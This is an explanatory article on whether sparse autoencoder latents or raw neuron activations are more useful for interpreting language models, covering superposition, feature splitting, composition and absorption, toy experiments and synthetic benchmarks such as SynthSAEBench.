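# Sparse autoencoder features or raw neuron activations: which is more useful to study when features split and combine

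## Neurons, sparse autoencoder latents, and what is being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each unit will stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a particular city. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into understandable parts. They came into wide use from 2023 on because the network's own neurons, the obvious parts to study, had turned out to be hard to interpret.

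SAE latents have their own problems, often splitting one concept across several latents, merging several concepts into one, or failing to activate on cases they should cover. A researcher could skip the SAE and study the network's activations directly, so it is fair to ask what the SAE adds.

### Activations, and where the neurons are

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes lists of numbers, called activation vectors, for each token. The main one is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update back. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

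Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer vector (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small), then applies a nonlinear function to each number. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting hidden values are the MLP activations. A second matrix turns them back into a shorter vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small), the MLP output, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

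In the broad sense, a neuron is one coordinate of any of these vectors, but some coordinates are more likely to be meaningful than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If a random invertible matrix is applied to a model's word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that read them, every coordinate changes but the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the individual coordinates to be meaningful. The same is true, or nearly so, of the residual stream and the MLP outputs. The hidden units of an MLP are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so mixing them would alter its effect. Such a layer has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a basis of this kind. A privileged basis makes meaningful properties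 more likely to line up with single coordinates, but does not guarantee it.

Published comparisons use SAEs trained on different activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) used the outputs of that model's first MLP layer. Being clearer than hidden MLP units is a much higher bar for an SAE than being clearer than residual stream coordinates, because there is some reason to expect individual MLP units to be meaningful.

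### Why single neurons are hard to read

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it active learns little about the input.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In symbols, an activation vector x with n coordinates is a weighted sum

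x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_G f_G, with G larger than n.

Each f is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current input, which is nearly always zero. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the f's must overlap, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. When few features are active at once, interference is rare, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of what remains. Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces this arrangement in very small networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when all five were usually present. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

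If the hypothesis holds, neurons will be polysemantic, because many of the feature directions f will have some component along any given neuron's coordinate. But polysemantic neurons do not imply that the hypothesis holds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of two features that are each aligned with a different neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the two directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons.

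Bricken and colleagues found another way that training can favour a mixed neuron, one that fires in several unrelated contexts. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron to distinguish four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires in one context, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires in two, so training favours the mixed neuron. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real language model. The answer matters for SAEs because only superposition calls for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, n directions are enough to undo the rotation in an n-dimensional space.

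### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrices E and D and the offsets b and c are learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function (ReLU in the early versions). The entries of z are the latents. A latent's activation value is its entry in z on a given input, and its decoder direction is its column of D. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but whether they are features is in doubt.

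Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S penalizes active latents, most simply by summing their activation values (an L1 penalty), and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The formula does not directly reward readable latents. Researchers hope to get them anyway, on the theory that the sparsest accurate description of the activations will also be the one in terms of the f's.

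A small example shows how this can succeed and how it can fail. Shi and colleagues consider three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions, uses them for both encoder and decoder, and has no offsets.

| Features present | Activation x | Encoder sums Ex | Latents z | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
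|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₂ at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| f₁ at 2 and f₂ at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| all three at 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

On the first input, the two raw coordinates, −1 and 1.73, don't reveal which feature is active, while the latents give the right feature at the right strength. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. On the second input, interference reduces f₁ from 2 to 1.5 and f₂ to 0, and the loss rises to 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9. On the third input, the three features cancel, so the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly but detects none of them. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has identified the features correctly.

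Later designs mostly change σ and the penalty. An L1 penalty grows with activation values, so training pushes them below their true size. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents by keeping only the k largest encoder sums on each input and setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs give every latent its own learned threshold and leave values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a sum of 0.3 becomes 0 and a sum of 2 stays 2, whereas a ReLU with an offset of −0.5 would turn the 2 into 1.5. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0. Gated and Matryoshka SAEs are also common. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, so that specialised latents later in the dictionary cannot replace general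 ones. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a few active latents.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose SAEs over stronger methods for finding sparse combinations, partly because SAEs scale more easily to large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as capable as one.

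Researchers choose the number of latents, so a dictionary with a hundred thousand latents is not evidence of a hundred thousand features. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents to the same 512 hidden units, and Leask and colleagues used sizes from 768 to 98,304 on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

Judging that a latent is wrong requires some idea of what it should have matched. Marks and colleagues use "features of the input" to mean the atomic, human-understandable concepts in the data. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes structure that is present in the activations from structure that the model's later computations use. If all of a model's inputs lie on a complicated curve, its activations will show the curve even if no later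 layer uses it. An input feature may therefore be a property of the data or a variable of the model, and the two may differ. In either sense, researchers have a complete list of input features only in artificial settings, where they wrote the list themselves. In a real language model, they have to rely on concepts they already know about.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and stretches that encode plain text. A split may follow a distinction that the model makes, or it may be an artifact of the SAE's size,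 and we can't tell which from the latents alone.

A composed latent stands for a combination of input features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active on any coloured shape. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one would then be active at a time, which the sparsity penalty rewards. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) suggest that a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing is a plausible case in real text.

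Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes the begins-with-S component along with everything else about the word. This lets the SAE use one fewer active latent without making the reconstruction worse. A researcher who looks through the inputs on which the first latent fires will conclude that it detects words beginning with S, because those inputs don't include the exceptions.

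Dictionaries can also be too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes parts of correlated features into single latents, which the paper calls hedging. Adding latents reduces hedging but makes the problems of larger dictionaries more likely.

### The worst case, and what it leaves open

In the worst case, where splitting and composition are common, Marks and colleagues see no obvious reason why an SAE should be more useful to study than the raw activations, though they note that earlier work had given evidence against this. It is therefore an empirical question whether an SAE still adds anything to the activations it came from if its latents commonly differ from input features.

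A sparse autoencoder's latents are a fixed function of the activations x, so they contain no information that x lacks, and they leave out the part of x that remains as reconstruction error. Any advantage they have must come from putting information in a form that is easier to find or act on.

"Raw activations" can mean single neurons, read one at a time, or the whole activation vector, which researchers usually read with a linear probe. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses all the coordinates at once and learns from labelled examples whether a chosen concept is present. Polysemanticity is a serious problem for reading single neurons, but it barely affects a probe, which can weigh thousands of mixed coordinates against one another. The probe's weakness is that someone must first choose the concept and collect the labels.

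In theory, a latent can sometimes recover information that a linear map cannot. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse on-off features stored in one dimension with opposite signs, so that the activation is a₁ − a₂. A ReLU recovers each strength almost perfectly when the features are rare, since it errs only when both are on. The best linear estimate never explains more than half of the variance. But this limit does not apply to a probe that only has to give a yes or no. With its threshold at one half, the probe detects the first feature exactly as well as the ReLU does.

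"Useful" is just as loose a word, and researchers have tested at least six things under it:

- readability, or whether a person or a language model can describe a unit well enough to predict when it will be active;
- recovery of known variables, in models where the researcher knows beforehand what the network has to keep track of, such as the position in a board game;
- intervention, in which a change to a few units should change one behaviour and leave the others alone;
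- detection of a concept named in advance;
- tracing a computation, that is, explaining an answer through a chain of units short enough to follow;
- discovery of things that nobody had thought to look for.

Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the next. For this reason, Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature. They point out that one can read a feature's value accurately without having identified its direction, and identify its direction without knowing whether the network uses it. The faults of latents also matter more for some tasks than for others. Absorption is bad for a detector, which should catch every case, while splitting may only give someone tracing a computation more pieces to collect.

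The worst case alone doesn't settle the matter, because neurons are mixtures too, and usually less convenient ones. A "blue square" latent is active when blue *and* square are both present, so its activity gives definite information about the input, even though the latent is narrower than one would like. The neuron Bricken and colleagues describe is active for citations *or* dialogue *or* HTTP requests *or* Korean. In the discussion under Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* (2024), one commenter argued that too much splitting is the better error for this reason, since one can still trace circuits through features cut into smaller pieces, but granted that complete splitting would take exponentially many latents.

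An opposite view appears in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Defenders of SAEs often say that a composed latent has the right content but breaks it down differently from the model. One reply was that the same is true of neurons, since every feature of the model is some combination of them, and that neurons describe the activations with no error, which no SAE does. The response was that knowing which concepts a model represents, but not how it organises them, is different from not knowing the concepts at all. This seems right if the latents are readable, which has to be measured, but it only favours SAEs over single neurons. A probe with good labels reads many neurons together, so the fact that each neuron is a mixture gives SAEs no advantage over the probe.

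## Artificial data with known features: when sparsity favours combinations

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features are in it and can check whether an SAE finds them. In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* that an SAE may learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves, and that better training would not prevent this because the combinations can give a lower loss. The first experiment on composed latents with artificial data tested this argument.

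### Why a frequent pair can earn its own latent

Till imagines a layer with three features. The first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. An SAE with three latents could have one for each feature. It could instead have one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, and none for feature 3. The encoder would then have to keep the first two latents inactive whenever both features are present, which it can do with negative weights.

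The second dictionary is sparser because it uses one active latent for the frequent pair instead of two, but it cannot reconstruct feature 3 at all. A rough calculation shows when this trade lowers the loss. Suppose the features are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, decoder directions have length 1, and the SAE has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. When features 1 and 2 occur together, two separate latents have activation values that add up to 2, for a penalty of 0.2. One latent pointing along the diagonal between them needs a value of only √2, for a penalty of 0.141. Leaving out feature 3 adds a squared error of 1 each time it occurs and removes a penalty of 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.9. The combination therefore gives a lower loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as feature 3, and frequencies in real text differ by far more than that. With λ = 0.01 the ratio rises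 to about 170, but then the SAE is under less pressure to be sparse. Till doubted that any setting of λ avoids both problems.

A fourth latent would let the SAE recover feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, the SAE may use the extra latent for a second mixture of the two common features. Till thought this could explain the many latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues had found. Their 512-latent SAE had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while their 16,384-latent SAE had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that larger dictionaries might be approaching a very fine-grained set of real features. On Till's account, the network may have only a feature for "the" and some features for topics, which the SAE combines. Till proposed checking whether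 the decoder direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. If it is, the split is probably an artifact.

The example of three colours and three shapes is the simplest case of the argument. Olah (2023) used it in *Distributed Representations*, taking it from a 1989 paper on neural codes. If strengths are fixed, the six separate latents and the nine pair latents both reconstruct every object perfectly, but the pairs reduce the L0 from 2 to 1. A researcher who widens the dictionary from six latents to nine and judges the result by sparsity will therefore prefer the pairs.

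### When combinations stop paying

Separate features are sometimes sparser than combinations. In the discussion of the Apollo Research post on activation space interpretability, one of its writers gave an example with two groups of nine features, where three in each group are active on average. A dictionary of 18 separate latents has an L0 of 3 + 3 = 6. A dictionary of all 81 pairs has an L0 of 3 × 3 = 9, because every active feature in one group pairs with every active feature in the other, so a well-tuned SAE will learn the 18 separate latents.

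More generally, if *a* features are active in one group and *b* in the other, pairs are sparser only if *a* × *b* is less than *a* + *b*. For positive whole numbers, this requires *a* or *b* to be 1. An object has one colour and one shape, so coloured shapes are close to the worst case for an SAE. The word "the" in a text on one topic has the same structure, since the token is one word and the text has one topic. Topics, tones and grammatical roles that overlap freely should cause fewer problems.

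Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest replacing sparsity with a criterion that does not always favour the pair. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The message consists of the latents' values and the decoder, and among SAEs that reconstruct equally well they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits in total. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with a large dataset nearly all of the cost lies in the latents. An on-off latent that is active with probability p costs

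H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. Two features A and B can have two latents, or three mutually exclusive ones (A alone, B alone, both). The table works this out for features that are each present in 10% of inputs.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
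| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third latent lowers L0 in both rows, but it shortens the description only when A and B usually occur together, in which case a latent for the pair is arguably sensible. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the criterion to images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. An SAE of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

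They also applied the idea to raw activations. For a layer of GPT-2 Small, they estimate 1,405 bits per token for a typical SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active, and 5,376 bits for the 768 raw coordinates at 7 bits each. This suggests that the SAE is a much more compact description, but it reproduces only 93% of the variance. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, which understates the problem. By a standard result of information theory, 768 numbers can be sent with 7% error in at most about 1,470 bits, so nearly all of the saving could come from the SAE's lower accuracy. The SAE's code could also be shortened, though. Their third figure, 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text, looks like a mistake, because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,000 bits.

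### A test in two dimensions

Anders, Neo and colleagues tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had two sets of features, {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂}. Every input contained exactly one x and one y, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network learned to compress the four features into two hidden numbers and recover the features with a ReLU. It stored x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions along one line, and y₁ and y₂ as opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The team then trained SAEs on the two hidden numbers.

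In the first experiment, the x and the y in an input always had the same strength. Five SAEs trained with the same settings all learned pairs, and only one found any of the original features. Trying five learning rates and values of λ from 0.01 to 1 did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, the two strengths varied independently, so the data no longer consisted of four fixed mixtures. To the team's surprise, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found single features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss by learning pairs.

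The team ran a third experiment to address a possible objection that if features never occur alone, the pairs are the real features. This time, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More of the best SAEs now found the original features, but many still did not, and no setting worked reliably.

The team also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, but it did not help. The angles between the four diagonals are the same as those between the four original directions, so a penalty that depends only on the angles between latents is the same for both solutions. When the team penalised the absolute value of the cosine, some latents converged on the same direction and stayed there. If two latents coincide and are perpendicular to the other two, the absolute cosines between one of them and the other three latents add up to 1. To reach a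 more useful position, that latent must pass through a point 45 degrees from the lines along which the other three lie, where the sum rises to 3/√2, about 2.1.

Commenters objected to the experiment. One pointed out that an SAE receives only points in a plane, which any pair of perpendicular axes describes equally well, so nothing in the data identifies the axes the experimenters had in mind. Another argued that the data favour the diagonals. In the first experiment, an x and a y of strength A always put the point on a diagonal. Reaching that point takes a total activation of 2A with latents along the original axes, but only √2·A with latents along the diagonals. This comparison is correct, although the commenter was not strictly right to call the diagonals the data's principal directions, because these data vary equally in all directions. The comparison also holds in the second experiment,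 where strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average total activation there is 1 along the original axes and about 0.94 along the diagonals.

Anders accepted the criticism, agreeing that the true features in the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE was not really learning composed features. For the second dataset, Anders said the explanation made the result much less surprising, and concluded that two sets of mutually exclusive features were not the best way to study the problem. Anders still thought that learning different axes would matter in a language model. In the toy setting, one can recover the original features by adding and subtracting latents, but it is not obvious how to recover "the" from separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C.

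In the third experiment, if the network still stores its features at right angles, the same arithmetic gives an average total activation of about 0.63 along the original axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. The loss now favours the original features, so the SAEs that missed them were failing to minimise it. Till had noted in the comments that many of the SAEs were not close to the best solution, and suspected that two dimensions left them too little room to escape from poor ones. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in early tests. The experiments therefore support Till's argument when features always occur in pairs, but they do not show that the penalty favours pairs when most features occur alone.

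Anders and colleagues expected the problem to shrink with larger sets. Two sets of n features give n² pairs but only 2n features, so as n grows, each pair becomes rare compared with the two features in it. The exception would be two features that almost always occur together.

Other remedies have been tested on real models, where the true features are unknown. A commenter on Till's post reported training an SAE with 8,192 latents on the MLP output of a one-layer model, with an added penalty on similar directions. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a penalty on latents that can be decomposed into others. On GPT-2 Large, this penalty reduced how often latents fired together and improved automated interpretability scores, and a stronger penalty had a stronger effect.

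Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When the networks had little room or were trained to keep their weights small, they placed words that occur together in similar directions. The overlap helps because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". If language models do the same, some of their features really are close together, and a penalty that pushes latents apart will distort them.

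### A combined latent against a single coordinate

An SAE that has learned only pairs may still be more useful than the raw activations, depending on how easily a researcher can recover the concept of interest from those pairs. The following example is made up for illustration.

A network stores three colours and three shapes in four hidden dimensions, with the colours 120 degrees apart in one plane and the shapes 120 degrees apart in another. The coordinates are those of a residual stream, so they have no reason to line up with either plane. One coordinate might respond to blue with 0.7, to red with −0.6 and to green with −0.1, and also to squares with 0.6, to circles with −0.5 and to triangles with −0.1. Its reading is then the sum for the object's colour and shape:

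| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Red | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Green | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

No threshold on this coordinate separates blue objects from the rest, because a green square has a higher value than a blue circle. With nine pair latents, an object is blue exactly when "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle" is active. Someone who looks at what activates each latent will see that these three share blue and can group them. So even an SAE whose latents match none of the six features can be much easier to read than a single coordinate.

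It is not easier to read than all four coordinates together. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of blue would find the blue direction, along which every blue object has a value of 1 and every other object has a value of −0.5. The SAE's only advantage over the probe is that nobody had to think of blue beforehand.

The advantage over single coordinates also shrinks as objects get more complicated. With four attributes of ten values each, an SAE could describe objects in several ways:

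| What each latent stands for | Latents needed | L0 | Latents to join for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Two values (attributes in two fixed pairs) | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| All four values | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With ten attributes, the last row would need ten billion latents. Real dictionaries are far smaller, so they can hold only the more common combinations, and a researcher who joins all the "blue" latents will miss the rarer blue things. The illustration favours SAEs if each combination involves few attributes and the dictionary covers nearly all the combinations.

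Splitting can also occur when there are no parts to combine. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread around a circle, which is a single feature with a continuous value, like the time of day. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs, and each increase in size lowered the loss slightly. There is no correct number of arcs, but researchers can still use a latent for a short arc to narrow down a point's position on the circle.

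### Thousands of features

The toy examples so far have had a handful of features. Two studies from 2026 used thousands and found that SAEs also fail for reasons that have little to do with combinations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The feature directions were random, and about 20 features were active at a time, each independently of the others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and how many were typically active. In a separate test on a real model, they found that SAEs with partly random weights score almost as well as ordinary ones.

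When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs (JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a decoder direction. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9%. The team thinks TopK did better because it forces exactly 20 latents to be active on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

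The features were independent, so no pair occurred together often enough to be worth a latent, and Till's argument does not explain these failures. Crowding probably explains many of them. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about 0.45 to the reading of any feature, compared with a signal of about 1. Even with the correct directions, an encoder would give several dozen inactive features readings as strong as those of active ones. The overlaps are much smaller in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, so the recovery rates probably do not apply to language models. The study does show that an SAE can explain most of the variance while having almost none of the right directions.

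*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is. Features with the same parent exclude each other, and there are weaker correlations across the whole set. The SAEs have 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to find.

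Each latent was scored as a detector of the feature whose direction it matched best. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are detected) and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, averaged 0.974 when trained on the raw activations with correct labels for the 4,096 most common features. The two scores don't cover exactly the same features, and only the probes had labels. Still, even when every feature is a direction in the activations, as SAEs assume, a probe trained with labels detects known features better.

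Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test single coordinates, but the outcome is fairly predictable from how the data was constructed. A random direction in 768 dimensions contributes about 0.036 of its strength to a typical coordinate and perhaps 0.12 to the coordinate it affects most, where the other active features add noise of about 0.21. Even the best single coordinate would therefore detect a feature poorly, far worse than the SAEs. The comparison is also about as favourable to SAEs as it could be, because random directions rule out features that line up with single neurons, and some features may do so in the hidden layer of an MLP, which has a privileged basis. The benchmark also leaves out the clusters of related features that Prieto and colleagues observed.

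The benchmark confirms that correlation between features causes SAEs to mix them. As the correlations grew stronger, the SAEs explained more of the variance but became slightly worse at detecting features. Another design, which picks its latents one after another, reconstructed the data best but had some of the worst latents. Its reconstruction improved as the features were packed more tightly, which suggests that it was fitting the interference between them.

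It is less clear which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and measured how close the nearest decoder direction was to each true feature. With 100 active latents, TopK had the highest average cosine similarity, 0.825, and Matryoshka the lowest, 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test ordinary TopK, but Matryoshka scored highest among their designs on a similar measure and on F1. The ranking seems to depend on how researchers train the SAEs and which features they count.

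This benchmark does not test compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail at it. For example, a probe that learned "blue" from squares and circles might do badly on blue triangles.

### Whether the combinations belong to the model

In artificial data the experimenter decides whether colours or coloured shapes are the true features, but a language model may be using the combinations. The Apollo Research post argues that activations from a single layer cannot show whether it is. Suppose a model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn the four pairs, because that gives an L0 of 1. It would learn the same latents if the later layers used the pairs, because its loss doesn't depend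 on those layers. In the example with 81 pairs, the SAE would make the opposite error, learning the 18 separate features even if the model computed with the pairs.

Olah explains that if each coloured shape has its own unit, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. If the network has separate units for colours and shapes, no weighted sum of them can do this. A linear probe does not help to tell the two cases apart, because it would detect red even in a network that had only units for coloured shapes and no feature for red.

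One person who replied to the Apollo Research post said that it should be possible to see from the activations that a space can be divided into colour and shape. This seems right, at least if colour and shape add together, because the difference between a blue square and a blue circle is then the same as the difference between a red square and a red circle, which anyone can check. The post's defenders answered that the model may still ignore structure that is present in its activations.

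Another commenter suggested changing a latent and checking whether the output changes as expected. The response was that a direction merely similar to one of the model's own would also have an effect, so the test can show that a latent matters but not that it is the right unit. A third commenter questioned whether the right unit matters. Red squares and red circles together make up all the red things, so adding up their effects on later layers gives the effect of red. On this view, researchers can describe the model's computation in whatever units are convenient, whether or not the model uses them. This is a good defence of an SAE with a latent for every pair, but a weaker one for a real SAE, which lacks latents for many of the rarer pairs.

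The post recommends using information from several layers, for example with transcoders, but its writers agreed with a commenter that ordinary transcoders have much the same problem. Single neurons have it too. The post describes an MLP in which ten hidden units together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, so no single unit represents x², and an SAE trained on the ten activations would be unlikely to find it. A probe could find x², but only if someone thought to look for it.

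A network might also need combinations to represent how features relate. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum of features cannot distinguish a duck sitting on a capybara from a capybara sitting on a duck. The network could mark the roles by transforming one of the two vectors before adding it, as in x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix. An SAE would then find two latents for every concept, one for each role. The network could also multiply the two vectors, which turns m features into as many as m² pairs. Many of these pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough while "inspiring architecture" is not. The paper presents this as conjecture. If it is correct, some of the latents that look like mistakes accurately reflect the network's representations, and a method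 for factoring them into their parts would be more useful than a penalty that prevents them.

A network can also encode order in how strongly a feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes a small transformer that copies two items in order. In one SAE trained on its activations, the strength of a single latent had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's attention to the first item minus its attention to the second. Scaling that latent made the model swap its outputs in 78% of the cases where the latent was active. Recording only whether the latent was on or off would not have revealed this role.

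*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) looked only at which latents were active, not how strongly. In artificial data with 70 features, the latents that were active in sufficiently wide SAEs for two features together were close to the union of those active for each alone. This did not hold in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, where adding an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switched off some of the latents that had been active for the noun. The paper also grouped words by how many active latents they shared, and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. In many of the settings tested, the best grouping by shared latents matched the human categories less well than the best grouping by whole raw activation vectors. Some of the missing information may be in the latents' strengths. But a researcher who wants to know which words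 a model treats as similar seems to gain nothing from replacing the activation vectors with lists of active latents.

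## How often latents split, combine and miss cases in language models

Researchers can count an SAE's mistakes on artificial data but not in a real language model, so they have compared SAEs of different sizes and SAEs trained from different random starting weights. They have also tested latents on the first letter of a word, a simple concept for which the right answer is known.

### "The" in mathematical prose

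Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023 and also traced how latents change between dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The smallest dictionary had three latents for words in technical writing, including the one for "the" in mathematical prose. The team linked latents from different dictionaries if they had similar activations on the tokens where one of them was active. Latents were merging as well as splitting, because some narrow latents had links to more than one broad latent instead of branching from a single one.

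The narrower latents also had narrower effects. In a one-layer model, researchers can easily calculate which next tokens a latent makes more likely. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted general terms such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology promoted "quotient" and "subgroup".

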